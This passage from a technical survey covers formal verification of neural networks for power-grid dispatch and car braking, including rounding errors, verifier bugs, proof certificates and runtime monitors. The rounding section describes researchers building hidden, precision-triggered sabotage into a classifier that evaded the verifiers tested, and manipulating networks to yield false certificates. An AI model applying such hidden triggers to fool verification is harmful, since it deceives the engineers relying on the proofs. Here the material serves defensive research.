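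Researchers next tried to include the worst case in training. In 2022 Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis published a method that solves an optimisation problem at every training step. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues note in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) that it was too slow for large neural networks. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis applied their GPU method to DC-OPF with N-1 limits. They also showed how to build constraints such as power balance into a query so that the verifier does not search impossible states.

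In *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024) moved to DC grids with 300 to 2,869 buses, the largest with 4,582 lines. Their neural networks have three layers of 50 or 100 units, and a final step cuts off any output beyond a generator's limits. A line can still become overloaded, or total generation can fail to match demand.

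A search started from the 50 worst sampled demands and changed them step by step to make the violation larger. On three of the four grids, it found violations almost twice as large as any in the data. A solver then had five hours to look for the worst case. On the grids with 793 and 2,869 buses, the solver found nothing significantly worse than the search had. A worse case could still exist, because only an upper bound can rule one out.

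Engineers can also prevent violations by design. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, describes neural networks with a repair layer that corrects each output to respect the limits. A verifier then has no violation to find, provided the repair works for every demand and the list of limits is complete. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* examines how large a correction an output may need, but its method found the exact maximum only for grids with 3 and 14 buses. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) instead calculates how much more a network's solution can cost than the best one, on grids with 57 to 1,354 buses.

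### Proofs with AC power flow

AC power flow is harder to verify because its equations multiply voltages together. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs on grids with 57 to 793 buses, again with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

In the "power" design, the neural network chooses the generator settings, and a conventional solver calculates the resulting voltages and flows so that generation and demand balance exactly. Bound propagation cannot handle the solver, which repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so the verifier can check the generator settings but not the lines. In the "voltage" design, the neural network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas give the flows, so the verifier can check every limit.

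The researchers also trained versions of both designs to reduce the verifier's upper bound on the violations. The table shows the bounds for the "voltage" design after this training, in per unit, meaning multiples of a reference value. The reference for voltage is the nominal voltage, and the reference for power in these test grids is normally 100 MW.

| Grid | Generator output | Line limits | Voltage |
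|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.73 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 17.20 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 4.66 | 2.12 | 0.35 |

A bound of 0.35 on the voltage means that a 400-kilovolt line could be up to 140 kilovolts outside its permitted range. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the limits, but by this they mean that they calculated a bound for each one, and most of the bounds are above zero. They point out that an operator can cap generator settings at the permitted maximum but cannot set voltages and line flows directly, so those need stronger guarantees.

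They also report that their training reduced the worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude. Much of this reduction may come from the verifier overestimating less. Without the special training, the bound for generator output on the 793-bus grid was 3,820 per unit, or 382,000 MW, 29 times the grid's total load. In 5,000 test cases, however, the largest violation was 0.75 per unit without the special training and 0.76 with it. The training makes the neural network much easier to verify, but these figures do not show that the network became much safer.

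A more basic problem is that the predicted voltages may differ from the real ones. On the 793-bus grid, they correspond to a demand that differs from the actual demand by about 15% on average at individual loads, and by 28% for reactive power. If an operator used the generator settings, the grid would settle at different voltages, which the proof does not cover. Giraud and colleagues plan to work on bounding the solver's results, which would allow proofs about the actual flows.

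### Networks that switch lines off

The OPF proofs assume a fixed set of lines. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that choose which lines to switch off. Operators can switch off lines that might start wildfires, but this may leave some consumers without power. On a 118-bus grid, a conventional program needs more than 15 hours to find the best choice, and operators have less than a day to decide. A neural network can suggest a set of lines almost immediately.

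The researchers searched for the most demand that could go unserved after the neural network switched the lines and the control room then adjusted the generators as well as possible. They allowed demand to vary by up to 25% in either direction. For their largest network, with nearly 10 million parameters, the search took about 31 seconds on the 118-bus grid and found a case with 42% more unserved demand than the worst of 100 random samples.

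On a 14-bus grid, the search mostly raised active power demand and lowered reactive power demand. Engineers would be unlikely to test this combination, because lower reactive demand normally makes a grid easier to supply. The researchers suggest that the combination led the neural network to switch off more lines.

The search gives a lower bound on the worst case, so the true worst case is at least as bad. It can therefore show that a neural network is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe. The researchers plan to develop an upper bound.

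### Collapse before the grid settles

All these calculations describe a grid that has settled into a steady state, but a grid can collapse before it settles. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency initially changes at a rate of

df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2HS)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the capacity of the generators still running. H is the inertia constant, which measures how much energy their rotating parts store. On a 50-hertz grid with S = 30,000 MW and H = 5 seconds, the loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.17 hertz per second. If nothing responds, it is 0.8 hertz too low after 4.8 seconds. With H = 2 seconds, which is more typical of a grid with many solar plants and few rotating generators, this takes only 1.9 seconds.

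A neural network that controls batteries would have to respond within that time, and its commands would change the frequency it measures next. Proving that the frequency stays within its limits is therefore a closed-loop problem, which none of the proofs above addresses. Giraud and colleagues leave even the slower limits, such as how quickly a generator can change its output, to future work. Grid size is also an obstacle. The 39-bus test grid has ten generators, so a simple model with an angle and a speed for each has 20 state variables, while the systems in the 2026 reachability competition had at most 12.

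Protection relays complicate the model further because they disconnect equipment while the voltage is still changing. Suppose four plants, A to D, absorb reactive power on a 400-kilovolt grid, and the loss of any one raises the voltage by 8 kilovolts. Relays disconnect B above 425 kilovolts, C above 432 and D above 440. If A fails when the voltage is 416, the voltage rises to 424 and the other plants stay connected. If A fails at 418, the voltage rises to 426 and B disconnects. Losing B raises the voltage to 434, so C disconnects, and losing C raises it to 442, so D disconnects too.

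An N-1 analysis without relays would give a final voltage of 426 kilovolts, only 6 above the limit. If the model includes the relays, an engineer can prove that B, C and D stay connected as long as the voltage is no higher than 417 kilovolts when A fails. The specification may still assume that only one plant fails by chance, but it must treat the other disconnections as consequences of that failure. If it assumes that at most one plant disconnects for any reason, the cascade is unreachable only because the assumption excludes it.

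### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* describes the blackout as the most serious event on the European grid in more than two decades. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its load and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

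ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel found a combination of many interacting factors, and neural networks are not among those that ENTSO-E lists. The blackout is still a useful test of what a specification has to contain. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the panel's findings:

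| Factor | What a specification would have needed |
|---|---|
| Oscillations | Equations for how the grid moves from second to second |
| Gaps in voltage and reactive power control | AC power flow, and realistic limits on how much each plant helps to control the voltage |
| Different practices in voltage regulation | Separate voltage limits and control rules for each area |
| Rapid reductions in output | An assumption about how fast generation can fall |
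| Generators that disconnected | The settings of their protection relays |
| Uneven ability to stabilise the grid | A separate description of each region instead of an average |

A specification based on DC power flow would have missed the overvoltage in the 2025 Iberian blackout, because a DC model keeps every voltage at its nominal value. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reported that the panel called the system's inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor.

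Even an AC model of the transmission grid might have been too coarse. The panel found that small solar installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid's voltage is within its limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Data from manufacturers showed that many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, switched off because of overvoltage at certain times that day. An engineer would have had to model local voltages as well, or assume how much solar generation disconnects at each transmission voltage. An engineer writing a specification before the blackout might not have had the manufacturers' data, which the panel received during its investigation.

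The time limits would also have to be much shorter than NERC's 30 minutes, because a grid can collapse in 90 seconds. A collapsed grid even satisfies the formula for line flows, because a line without power carries no load and is therefore within its rating. The unsafe set therefore has to include loss of supply, for example as every state in which the grid serves less than a stated share of demand.

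The model should also include automatic emergency measures. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes that the panel assessed the system defence plans, which operators prepare to stop a disturbance from spreading. A common measure is to disconnect some consumers when the frequency falls too far. This helps restore the balance between generation and demand, but it also leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. A measure could therefore satisfy a specification that covers only frequency and still make an overvoltage worse.

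## Keeping a proof valid in the deployed system

A proof about a neural network applies to a fixed set of parameters, usually with exact arithmetic, under stated assumptions about the network's surroundings. The deployed system in a car or control room rounds its numbers, receives software updates and encounters conditions outside those assumptions. Any of these differences can mean that the proof, though still correct, no longer applies to the deployed system.

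### Rounding

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating point, a number format that keeps only a limited number of digits. Single precision, which uses 32 bits, has no way to represent 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. The sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, the result is 1 in either order.

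Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like this into a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that certain results trigger wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of addition and, on the same type of processor, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected the sabotage in the precision-sensitive version.

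Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has sabotaged. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not affect the network's answer. They then found slightly changed images that the running network classified differently. Five ways of running the same network produced different rounding errors, so they had to search for such images separately for each one.

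For normally trained networks, the practical danger seems small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified program that certifies robustness, and found false certificates only when the permitted image change was about 0.000002 or less. A search found none at the limits usually used for these networks, which are 0.141 to 0.3.

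Murray then manipulated the networks by adding a large constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. The two almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the rounding errors remain. The digit network's accuracy hardly changed, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. A network that classifies small colour photographs had at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%. A company that buys a network from a supplier therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than one that trains its own.

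The remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary. If rounding changes an output by at most δ anywhere in the input set X, the engineer proves

f(x) ≤ c − δ for every x in X

and the running network then stays within the original limit c. Murray calculates a margin of this kind. The resulting method rejected every certificate with a known counterexample, and lost few valid ones except on the colour photographs. Szász and colleagues expect that practical guarantees will need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations. The specification should therefore name the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once.

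Developers also quantise networks, storing their numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. With four bits after the binary point, the smallest step is 1/16, so a weight of 0.47 becomes 0.5. This changes the network far more than floating-point rounding does. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found that safety results were mostly the same with 8, 16 and 32 bits, although the counterexamples differed. *QEBVerif* (2022) presents a method that bounds the difference between a network and its quantised copy, and an engineer can use that bound as δ.

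The engineer can instead verify the quantised network directly, which avoids floating point. But *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that this problem is PSPACE-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as verifying a ReLU network, which is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe it is harder.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also report a proof that is wrong even in exact arithmetic. To find such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. A verifier that claims a proof in one of these cases must contain a bug. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all claimed such proofs. Kaulen and colleagues included a set of such cases in the 2025 competition.

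α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library that mishandled average pooling, an operation that averages small patches of an image. The library assumed that the distance between patches always equals their width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A manufacturer that had run one verifier to check the other could have received the same wrong answer twice.

A proof certificate gives stronger protection. It records the proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that engineers then need to verify only this checker, since the verifier is too complex to verify.

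*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate as a tree of case splits, with a small proof at the end of each branch. The two-unit network y = ReLU(d) − 2 ReLU(d − 0.5) shows how this works. A counterexample to the claim that y never exceeds 0.6 would need y > 0.6. The certificate has two branches:

| Case | What must hold for a counterexample | Combined result |
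|---|---|---|
| The second unit outputs zero | y = d, d ≤ 0.5, y > 0.6 | 0.6 < 0.5 |
| The second unit outputs a positive number | y = 1 − d, d ≥ 0.5, y > 0.6 | 0.6 < 0.5 |

For each branch, the certificate lists the numbers to multiply the conditions by so that their sum is a contradiction. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds, without having to search for anything.

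In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a checker for Marabou's certificates that uses exact arithmetic. They proved its central calculation correct, but have not yet proved the whole program correct. On 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot, the checker took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's own checker. A manufacturer could accept that delay for a small network, since the manufacturer needs to run the check only once per software version.

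If a rounding error inside the verifier leads to a false proof, the proof check fails and the user gets a warning, according to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). A true claim can fail the check if the verifier records a flawed proof of it. Even a perfect checker that uses exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding on the car's computer.

### What a change invalidates

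A retrained network needs a new check, but the engineer can keep much of the other work:

| Change | What the engineer must redo | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | The check of the network, and tests of its perception errors | The specification and the proof of the control envelope |
| New processor or software library | The bound on rounding errors, and measurements of the response time | The proof in exact arithmetic |
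| Different tyres or brakes | Braking tests and, if the car brakes less well, the check of the network | The envelope proof, if it covers any braking rate |
| New power line | The flow coefficients, and every proof that uses them | The ratings of unchanged equipment |
| Extension of the ODD to snow | The assumptions about grip and visibility, and every proof that relies on them | The results for the old conditions |

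The highway envelope of Prebet and colleagues holds for any permitted values of braking, acceleration and reaction time, so an engineer can update these values with new measurements without repeating the proof.

A proof about the network itself can sometimes remain valid after a small update. The output of the two-unit network never exceeds 0.5, and the limit is 0.6, so any new version whose output differs by at most 0.1 over the whole input range still meets the limit. The developer has to prove that the difference stays within 0.1, because a comparison on sampled inputs could miss a larger difference. If the difference is too large, the verifier can still start with the case splits from the old certificate, but each branch needs a new proof.

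### Which assumptions a monitor can check

Some assumptions about the system's surroundings can be checked while it runs, but others fail without warning, or their failure is detected too late to respond.

| Part of the specification | What a monitor can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | The speed, and the distance at which an obstacle first appears | An obstacle that no sensor detects |
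| Dynamics of the car | Rain, temperature, wheel slip and brake pressure | Ice further along the road |
| Behaviour of others | Whether the car ahead is braking harder than assumed | Whether it is about to |
| Observation | The current sensor range, and disagreement between radar and camera | An error that all the sensors share |
| Network | The software version, and the time between commands | A wrong property in the original proof |
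| Grid topology | Whether the reported switch positions match a configuration that the proof covers | A switch that reports the wrong position |
| Grid demand | Whether each load is within the assumed range | Generators that will disconnect at an unexpected voltage |
| Unsafe set | Whether the system enters a listed state | A kind of harm that nobody listed |

Even when a monitor can detect a change, the system needs time to adapt. Suppose fog reduces a car's sensor range to 30 metres. With half a second between commands and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop within that range only at speeds up to 16.2 metres per second (58 kilometres per hour). A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows gently, by 2 metres per second squared, needs 1.9 seconds to reach that speed. The proof does not cover an obstacle that appears 30 metres ahead during those 1.9 seconds. To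 stay covered by the proof, the car would have to start slowing before the fog becomes that thick, which requires another assumption about how quickly visibility can fall.

Maintenance creates a similar problem in a grid. When a line is out of service, power takes other routes, so a proof for the complete grid no longer applies. The monitor can detect this from the switch positions and stop using the network's advice. To keep using the advice, an operator also needs proofs for the maintenance configurations. The 118-bus test grid has 186 lines, so taking one out of service at a time gives 186 more configurations, each with its own list of possible failures.

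A monitor can also check whether an input lies in a region covered by a proof. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on machine learning, describe how to find such regions. Engineers group similar training examples that have the same label, then use a verifier to calculate how far from the centre of each group the network's answer stays the same. The proof shows that the answer is constant inside these "safe regions", though not necessarily correct. The system can treat answers for inputs outside them with more caution.

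### Simplex, shields and projection

If the network may give an unsafe command, another component can replace or correct the command. Jackson and colleagues describe the Simplex arrangement, in which a high-performance controller such as a neural network runs alongside a simpler, carefully developed one. Engineers define a recovery region, the states from which the simpler controller can always keep the system safe, and that controller takes over when the system reaches the region's edge. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

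For the braking car, the invariant set of states with a safety margin of at least zero can serve as the recovery region. At 20 metres per second, the simple controller must then take over if the gap is below 43.3 metres and the network has not ordered full braking. Prebet and colleagues point to VeriPhy, a method that generates such a monitor from a proved model and also proves that the monitor's computer arithmetic is correct.

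A shield interferes less than a Simplex controller, because it removes only the unsafe options and lets the network choose among the rest. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking, and only accelerating is unsafe. A Simplex controller would brake, but a shield would let the car hold its speed. Developers can also use a shield during training, so the network learns under the same restrictions it will have on the road.

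Projection suits outputs that vary continuously, such as generator settings. It replaces the network's output u with the closest permitted one:

u* = the u′ in S that minimises ‖u′ − u‖

where S is the set of permitted outputs. Suppose generators A, B and C must supply 200 MW, and A and B share a line rated at 150 MW. If the network proposes 90, 80 and 30 MW, the line would carry 170 MW. The closest permitted settings are 80, 70 and 50 MW. But if C can produce only 45 MW, no permitted settings exist, and the operator needs another generator or has to disconnect some consumers. A proof about a projection step must therefore show that S is never empty under the stated assumptions.

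### Needless interventions and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor that never lets the car move prevents every collision the car could cause by moving, but it also makes the car useless. Less extreme monitors can still intervene too often. If a monitor checks a car's commands ten times a second and wrongly triggers braking once in a million checks, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day, this would happen more than 400 times a day, and a driver behind might not react in time.

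Automatic emergency brakes act only when a collision is very close, which can be too late to prevent it. A monitor could hand control to a human instead, but Jackson and colleagues warn that people become less attentive when they have little to do.

The fallback also has to be safe in the state where it takes over. A car that stops in a tunnel can cause a rear-end collision, and one that stops in front of a fire station can block an ambulance. On a grid, a monitor might reject a network's output and disconnect the batteries that the network controls. If they were supplying 1,000 MW, the grid would lose as much power as when a large power station fails. Holding the last accepted output avoids this sudden loss, but it can become dangerous as demand changes.

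The recovery region must account for such effects. For the batteries, it should include only states in which the rest of the grid can replace their output quickly enough. If no such state exists at a certain hour, the operator has no safe fallback then and should not start using the neural network.

### Whether a proved monitor is enough

If the monitor blocks every unsafe command, developers may not need to prove anything about the network. The same monitor can supervise a network of any size, including one too large for any verifier, and the monitor's proof stays valid when developers retrain the network. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that networks can be made fault-free, which is another reason to place the guarantee in the monitor.

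The case for checking a network's outputs before they are used is particularly strong for slow grid decisions. A conventional program can calculate the power flows that the proposed settings would produce and reject the settings if any limit is broken. The program only has to check them for the present demand, whereas a proof about the network has to cover every permitted demand.

A monitor enforces only the properties it checks. One that checks only for rear-end collisions won't stop the car from running a red light. In a Simplex system, both controllers may also depend on the same perception network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the monitor doesn't register the pedestrian either and doesn't intervene. Jackson and colleagues therefore count perception among the parts that a conventional Simplex safety case must still justify, and designed Certified Control to avoid this.

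Prebet and colleagues give further reasons to verify the network. Some systems have no obvious fallback, and a verifier can reveal unsafe behaviour that never appears in a simulator. It can also help estimate how often the network gives unsafe commands. That rate matters because every use of the fallback carries some risk. If a car makes a fallback stop every 1,000 hours and one stop in 10,000 leads to a death, the fallback alone causes one death per ten million hours, which is the EU's entire indicative allowance. A network that triggers the fallback ten times as often would cause ten times the allowed deaths, even with a perfect monitor.

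A monitor that has been proved correct can replace a proof about the network for one narrow claim, if its inputs are reliable and its fallback is safe. The manufacturer still needs evidence about the network to show that the whole car is safe enough, but this evidence can be statistical.

### The proof in a safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method the University of York published in 2021, specifies where the proof fits in the safety case. It divides work on a learned component into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers derive the safety requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and a proof that the network meets a requirement belongs to the verification stage. In the deployment stage, engineers check whether the component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle.

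For the braking car, a fragment of the safety case might make this claim:

*At speeds up to 20 metres per second, the car stops before any stationary obstacle in its lane that comes into view at least 50 metres ahead.*

The supporting evidence is a proof that the network orders full braking whenever the measured distance is 50 metres or less. If measurements can be 10% too long, the car may have only 45.5 metres in which to stop, and it needs 43.3. The proof depends on these assumptions:

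| Assumption | Evidence before approval | In-service data that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking achieves at least 6 m/s² | Track tests with worn tyres and hot brakes, on every permitted surface and slope | Full braking that achieves less |
| Measured distances are at most 10% too long | Comparison with surveyed distances in all permitted light and weather | A larger error, calculated afterwards from how far the car drove to the obstacle |
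| Commands are at most 0.5 seconds apart | Timing tests with the computer under full load | A longer gap between two recorded commands |
| Rounding does not change the decision to brake | A calculated bound, or a proof for the deployed arithmetic | A recorded input for which the car's network and the verified model decide differently |
| The car runs the verified version | A checksum of the parameter file | A different checksum in any car |

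The claim covers only stationary obstacles, so moving obstacles need a separate claim. Another part of the safety case must show that obstacles normally come into view early enough.

Jackson and colleagues compare a safety argument to a chain in which every link needs its own justification. Here the proof is one link and the braking tests are another. If 300 independent brakings all reach 6 metres per second squared, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of brakings fall short. Although the mathematics is certain, the chance that the car stops in time is therefore no better established than this test result.

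The manufacturer should decide before launch which data to record. It must legally report certain events, but these may not include a hard stop that ends without a collision, even though such a stop directly tests the braking assumption.

Suppose the fleet's records show that full braking on one permitted surface reaches only 5.5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 46.4 metres to stop but may have only 45.5. The manufacturer can exclude that surface from the ODD, reduce the maximum speed from 72 to 71 kilometres per hour, or retrain the network to brake from a measured distance of 51 metres.
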